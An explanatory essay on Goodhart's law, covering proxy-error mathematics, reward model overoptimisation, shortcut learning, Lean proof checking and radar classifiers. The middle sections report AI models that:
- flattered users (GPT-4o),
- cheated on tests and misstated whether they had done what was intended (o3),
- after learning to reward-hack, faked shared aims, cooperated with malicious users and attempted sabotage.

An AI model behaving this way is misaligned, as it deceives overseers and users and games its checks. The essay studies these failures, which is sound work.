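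Suppose a funding agency ranks 1,000 scientists by a score based on citations. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and for 990 of them the score equals their quality. The other ten have an average quality of 5, but each wrote a paper that became famous for reasons unrelated to merit, which added between 100 and 1,000 points to their score. If the agency funds the top 50, it funds those ten and the best 40 of the rest, with an average quality of about 8.8. If it funds only the top ten, the average falls to 5, the same as if it had chosen at random.

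*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the error is independent of the goal, that it has a heavy tail, and that very large errors are much more common than equally large goal values. As the bar for acceptance rises, the average goal value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options, so all the extra score is error. The paper also proves that if the error is independent and has a tail thinner than an exponential one, and the goal has no upper limit, raising the bar raises the average goal value without limit.

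El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied several such combinations of goal and error. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, and strong when it becomes negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead classify cases by what happens to the goal itself. They call the law benign if the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The table uses these newer definitions.

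| Goal | Error | Average goal value as the bar rises | Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with a smaller variance than the goal | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of the goal | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of the goal | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent of the goal | Keeps rising | None |
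| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and largest where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

The normal case stays harmless even if the error is related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal value above a high bar m is then close to

m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Their condition that the goal varies more than the error guarantees that it is positive. So if goal and error are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns against it.

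With exponential errors, the goal levels off because the errors are memoryless: if an error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same however high the threshold is. Once the score needed for selection is so high that every option needs a large positive error to reach it, good options tend to exceed it by no more than bad ones, and the score no longer distinguishes between them. This does little harm if the errors are small, because the goal levels off near its maximum.

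When errors follow a power law, an error that has to pass a higher threshold also tends to exceed it by more. Suppose an option needs a score above 3 to be selected, and errors larger than x exceed x by x/2 on average. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 2, and if selected, it scores 1 above the bar on average. A worthless option needs an error above 3, and if selected, it scores 1.5 above the bar on average. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this effect strong for that reason, although the average goal value of the selected options eventually only returns to the overall average.

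The same correlation can therefore support very different amounts of selection, depending on how the errors are distributed. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all options. That limit is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because the theory behind them assumes very small errors. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, however, their formula implies that the score remains informative until selection reaches around one option in 50 billion.

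El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are likely when an algorithm changes the world it acts on. They simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm recommends. The proxy underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the goal across all the algorithms was still 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, and it depends on a large error in one number.

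### When errors depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and small departures from independence can matter more than the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which no error has a heavy tail and the errors average zero at every level of the goal. The goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Options with goal values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and the proxy measures all other options exactly.

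An outstanding option could score above 6, but only one option in a billion is that good. Middling options with lucky errors score that high more than a million times as often. As the threshold rises, nearly every option above it is middling, and the average goal value of the selected options cannot exceed 1. The proxy is most accurate for the very best options, but they are too rare to raise the average much.

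The effect of selection also depends on whether large errors occur where the goal is high or low. In the last row of the table, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that they occur mainly where the goal is low, so raising the bar selects bad options. The average goal value then falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. Doubling a high bar cuts the average to a quarter if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and to an eighth if it falls as 1/x³. A heavier tail is therefore not always worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the goal has no minimum and its average value falls without limit as the bar rises, even though the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal.

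Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do depend on the goal, which would explain why experiments with reward models have found harm from errors that look light-tailed.

### Proxies that leave something out

A goal often has several parts, and a proxy may count only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and always wants more of each. A shared limit, such as money, time or space on a screen, keeps the person from having as much of everything as they want. A program increases the features in a fixed proxy as far as it can.

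Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value of the site is the sum of the four. The shared limit is that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others:

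| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the program does what the designers want, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, every further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The program keeps going because it can always take a little from an omitted feature and use it to raise one the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem follows from this. It states that if the program settles anywhere, every omitted feature will be at its minimum.

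The losses need not be disastrous, but the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which they can become arbitrarily large. First, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one feature omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

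The website example shows what happens if either condition fails. If a law kept diversity and well-being at 5 or above, the program would have to stop at the second row, the best possible outcome. If the limit were a budget of 100 points, each worth the same wherever the site put it, moving points from diversity to revenue would leave the true value at 100. When the first condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that some proxy avoids the forced loss, and the designers may not have chosen that proxy.

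The model also assumes that features affect each other only through the shared limit. If better engagement directly improved well-being, for example, leaving well-being out of the proxy would do less damage. If the program could hold every omitted feature constant, a suitable proxy would measure true gains exactly, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this would be hard when nobody has a full list of those features.

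### Does every proxy fail under enough pressure?

Selecting more strictly on a proxy keeps improving the goal if the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, or if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors. Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, which suggests that selecting on a proxy always separates it from the goal, is therefore false if taken literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risks from AI, warns that a positive correlation does not show that maximising a proxy will maximise the goal, but it also rejects the claim that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

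In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The mathematics does not establish that strong failure is the default, since the proofs of harm have narrow conditions too. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in real proxies.

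The second part has better support. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran two calculations with power-law errors and the same overall correlation between score and goal, above 0.99999. When the goal was bounded, trouble began when selecting roughly the top one in 250 by score. When the goal also followed a power law, it began at about the top one in four million. A developer who knew only the correlation could not have told these cases apart.

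A small mistake in the proxy can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a program whose reward is correct except that it includes a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate step. Suppose reaching the real goal gives 100 points, but the program must then wait 50 turns before it can try again, for an average of about 2 points a turn. If staying at the intermediate step gives 5 points a turn, the program will stay there and never reach the goal.

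There is less evidence from practice. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard scored the chosen sentences by how closely they matched sentences that people had marked. When the researchers asked people to rate the output of ten of the systems, the ratings correlated poorly with the scores, and the scores had become less informative with use. The researchers call this initial evidence, and it comes from a single leaderboard.

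*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that failure is inevitable. It considers a program that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. In one example, software that runs a power grid is rewarded for avoiding outages. The software could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the number of outages but risk a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid this once they thought of it, but there would be too many other tricks to list.

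Their theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the goal the proxy must contain for the program to stay above a safety threshold. The program needs alternatives because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. The minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed. They estimate that it could be millions or billions of terabytes for a complex task.

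That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which the program generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them. People's judgements probably lie between perfect generalisation and none, since a few broad principles apply to many outcomes. The theorem does not cover that case.

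Weaker optimisation can help even within their framework. They prove that for any limit on how much information a proxy can contain about the goal, however low, some proxy within that limit does better than no information, provided that the program optimises for it weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

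## Reward signals as proxies: evidence from trained agents and language models

Some proxies can be optimised further than others before the results get worse, and researchers have measured this most closely for the rewards used to train chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train the model to continue huge amounts of existing text, and then to give answers people find useful. Nobody can write down a formula for a useful answer, so the second stage needs a proxy.

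### From human ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first look at pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores as the reward.

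Training on human ratings can depart from what people want at each step. The ratings used as labels record which answer someone liked on reading it, which may not be the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. The reward model then estimates how people would rate answers that nobody has compared, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

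A small quirk in a reward model can spread to later models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI described in April 2026. One of its reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers that did not. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their output to train new models, which picked up the same habit. A less noticeable quirk, such as a slight preference for a confident tone, would probably have lasted longer.

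### How the true score rises and then falls

To find out when optimisation has gone too far, researchers need to measure the goal as well as the proxy, but paying people to judge answers at every stage of training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

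They optimised against the reward model in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the language model never changes. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

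If d is the square root of this divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed one of two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how sharply the curve bends back down.

For best-of-n sampling, setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.15, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain would reach zero at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows that the gain reaches zero about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

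The reward model's own score, meanwhile, kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress while the answers got worse. The researchers settled on the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they then checked it on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

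Gao and colleagues used the four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant to explain the fall. Independent, normally distributed errors would have slowed the rise but not reversed it, although heavy-tailed errors could in principle have done so. The researchers attributed the fall mostly to extremal failure, because the optimised answers became less and less like those in the reward model's training data. They did not expect adversarial failure, since models in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

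Their formula also suggests a partial remedy. Suppose developers stop k times along the way, collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. Each stretch then covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd to the gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances are additive. The paper did not test this.

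The main limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the gold score is another model's output. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which is also present in real training.

Similar behaviour appears in some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from these methods, using another language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers. The curve described the results accurately. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not remove the problem, since the comparisons are still a limited sample of what people think.

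Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly with

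√(min{log M, K}).

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum real gain by only 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. The underlying theory assumes that the true quality of answers follows independent draws from a normal distribution, so it offers little guidance on goals with rare, extreme values.

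### Why the true reward turns down, and when to stop

The same rise and fall appears in agents far simpler than a chatbot. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small artificial worlds in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. These included grids that an agent had to cross, some beside a cliff, as well as branching trees and sets of situations with random links between them. For each world they drew two random reward functions, made one the true reward, and blended the two to get proxies at varying distances from it.

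In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased, which shows that this pattern can occur without a language model or an opponent. The percentage is not an estimate for real systems, because it depends on the mixture of worlds and nobody designs a reward by blending random numbers.

Their explanation is geometric. Each possible way of behaving is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together, these points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the total reward rises steadily as the agent moves in that direction. If the proxy and goal directions are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can still raise the proxy reward by moving along the face, but this may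 lower the goal reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work up to ten hours a day. Its reward is one point for each hour it spends moving boxes. Its owners also want it to check boxes for damage, and they value an hour of checking at two points. At first, the robot spends two hours on each task and six hours idle.

| Hours moving | Hours checking | Reward | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
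| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After the second row the robot has no idle time left, and it can increase its reward only by giving up checking.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training before it lowers the goal. The rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. If the proxy's direction has length 1, a step at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy by cos φ per unit of distance. The goal could lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the step, so the step might lower the goal if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ.

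For the robot, the two directions are about 63° apart, so sin θ is 0.89. The first stretch gains 1 point per unit of distance, which is above 0.89, so training continues. In the second, swapping an hour of checking for an hour of moving gains 1 point over a distance of √2, or 0.71 per unit. This is below 0.89, so the rule stops training at the second row.

If the owners had cared only about moving boxes after all, stopping there would have lost them 2 points out of 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule guarantees nothing if the real angle is larger than θ. Estimating θ takes some information about the goal, such as expert judgements of a sample of behaviour, and in large environments the calculations take a lot of computing power.

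### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had added to its existing rewards. OpenAI explained, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

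A signal that is informative by itself can weaken the main reward's influence just by taking up part of the total. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 5 points and a flattering one 4, while users' ratings give the honest answer 3 points and the flattering one 6. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 4.6 to 4.4.

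The ratings also record how someone felt just after reading an answer, while the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, acknowledged that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI released the update after its usual evaluations and small user trials found no problems, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and relied on the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a new version has the same flaw as a reward based on whether they like its answers.

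It is uncertain how much of the damage the thumbs-up data caused, because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI gives only an "early assessment" that changes which looked beneficial individually may together have caused the problem. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removes one change at a time.

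### Models that cheat on their tests

The GPT-4o update went wrong because people's approval is a weak guide to what is good for them. Software that scores programming tasks by running a model's code can also have loopholes, though it looks safer than relying on approval. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the goal. A model can do this by interfering with the scoring or finding a stored copy of the answer instead of solving the problem.

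*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports how often models cheated, focusing on OpenAI's 2025 model o3. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

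The measured rates of cheating are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records of each run. When it tried both methods on runs by an older model, both found the same two cases, reading the records found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that reading the records missed.

o3 might have misunderstood some tasks, and for some it maintained that it had done what users wanted. But in one case METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions also made little difference. According to figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated on one task in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each wording, the increase could be due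 to chance, but the request did not reduce the cheating. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so its cheating is evidence of habits rewarded in earlier training on tasks much like these. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in similar scenarios and also found that o3 cheated by far the most, though its results relied on a single language model as judge. Developers have since replaced all five, so the cheating rates do not describe current models.

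Cheating on a programming test does little harm by itself, and METR called most of what it saw annoying rather than dangerous. The greater worry is that a model rewarded for cheating may learn other bad behaviour too. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported giving a model information about ways to cheat and training it on programming tasks from the company's own training, chosen because their scoring had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In tests unrelated to programming scores, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage.

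Standard safety training with chat-style questions made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. Three other measures were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Because the researchers supplied the information and chose the loopholes, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

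METR warns that simply punishing any cheating a monitor detects is risky, because it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR would rather use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and close them.

### When the safety test becomes the target

Tests of a model's behaviour are also proxies, and developers can train on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic trained on such tests. In the company's tests, a model acting as an agent faces a fictional dilemma in which it could achieve its aim by doing something clearly wrong. The three main tests gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose the wrongful act in 22% of cases on average.

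The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved properly, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values before declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases like these tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on similar dilemmas, it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

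Training worked better with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain from doing wrong. This set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like dilemmas, yet it reduced misbehaviour on the tests by as much, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. A model trained on answers that Claude had not revised to fit Anthropic's written principles had a misbehaviour rate of 19%.

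The comparison is useful because the audits were not used in training, so they could still show which improvements were real. The audits are also finite, and Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out harmful behaviour that all of their tests would miss. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

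In mathematics, a reward can come much closer to the goal. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. If the checker works and the statement is the intended one, an accepted proof is correct. The discrepancy ξ is then zero for every accepted proof, no matter how extensive the search that found it.

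The largest demonstration came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, the volunteers who maintain the language and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four conditions they checked:

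- The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

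Only the last two conditions concern the proof's content, and the third is the easiest to overlook. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains why AI-generated code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. According to the post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 papers with code have code that does not even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. Readers who took the presence of Lean code to mean that a computer had checked the main result were relying on a proxy.

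The checker could also be a weak point. Bugs in Lean's core turned up in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. He still built one of the two formally verified checkers, which removes most of the opportunity to exploit such bugs.

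Even a perfect checker measures only whether a statement has a correct proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main aim, conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. Solutions were a good sign of understanding because people could hardly produce them without it. The medallists fear that AI companies, by treating famous problems as a benchmark, will produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them.

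If they are right, this resembles the causal failure described earlier. The declaration does not measure the damage, and accepts that AI could also help people understand mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard for understanding has always shifted. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can take in, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI systems' work in the same way. Nguyen and the medallists agree that the value lies in understanding, but nobody has a checker for that. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate for the Riemann proof by looking forward to the work that will explain its new ideas.

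## Training on substitute data: simulations, synthetic images and borrowed settings

A model trained on substitute data can learn something that holds only in the setting the examples came from, even if every label is correct. For example, a model that recognises vehicles on a test range may fail on a battlefield, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is valid anywhere.

### How a model learns a shortcut

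Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

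The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels to sort the training pictures equally well, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues classify such rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on held-back data. A shortcut works on both but fails when the setting changes, whereas the intended rule still works. A developer who tests only on held-back data therefore cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule.

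Training favours the rule that gives the lowest loss. Suppose half the photographs in a training set show tanks, and 90% of the tank photographs have cloudy skies while 90% of the others have sunny skies. A rule based only on the sky is right 90% of the time. A rule based on the shape of a tank is right 85% of the time, because some tanks are well hidden. If training can produce only one of these rules, it will produce the sky rule, and adding another million photographs with the same pattern would not change that. Where the weather is unrelated to the presence of tanks, the sky rule is right only half the time, while the shape rule is still right 85% of the time.

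Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. If 80% of the scans from one hospital and 10% of those from another show pneumonia, a model that recognises only the hospital can classify 85% of an equal mixture correctly by predicting pneumonia for every scan from the first and none from the second.

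### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes two rules do equally well on the held-back data and the data give no reason to prefer either, which is called underspecification. If the shape rule in the tank example had also been right 90% of the time, which rule the model learned might have depended on the parameters' random starting values. Two contractors could then deliver models with the same test score, but in the new place one would be right 90% of the time and the other 50%. To tell them apart, the buyer would need something the original data lacked, such as plenty of photographs of tanks in sunshine.

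### The tank detector said to have learned the weather

People often illustrate shortcut learning with a story about the US Army. In a common version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees without tanks, and trained a neural network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones.

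This probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects decades of retellings. None of them can be traced to a report of the experiment, and they disagree on whether it took place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and on whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread the story in 1992. He told it twice in nearly the same words, and one version calls it a "legend", as the blog post *Detecting Tanks* points out.

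The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say in the email that anyone had checked this.

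The speaker may have been describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group's methods included a step that removed overall brightness from the images, so the system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story.

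The essay argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake either, because developers now standardise brightness, alter training images at random and usually start from a network that has already learned from a large general collection. The argument is fair for brightness, but these precautions do not stop a network from using other features of the background. The essay accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but argues that the story exaggerates it.

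### What radar networks learn from the ground

The best real counterpart to the tank story comes from synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition software on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A network given the whole image scored 99.1%.

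Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2004. The training and test images share the same radar echoes from the ground, known as clutter. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the link between vehicle and background to the clutter's texture and to how strong the clutter is relative to the vehicle's echo.

The blanked images show that the background is enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is visible. To test that, Shaya used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, training networks on images from bare soil and sandstone and testing them on images from a factory, a town and a wood.

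| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by eight points, so the network given whole images had been relying on the background. But the vehicle-only network, whose images still included a little ground around each vehicle, also lost most of its accuracy, so the background explains only part of the drop. Shaya had taken the kinds of precautions that the essay on the tank story recommends. He started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, adjusted the contrast of the training images, and randomly flipped and shifted them.

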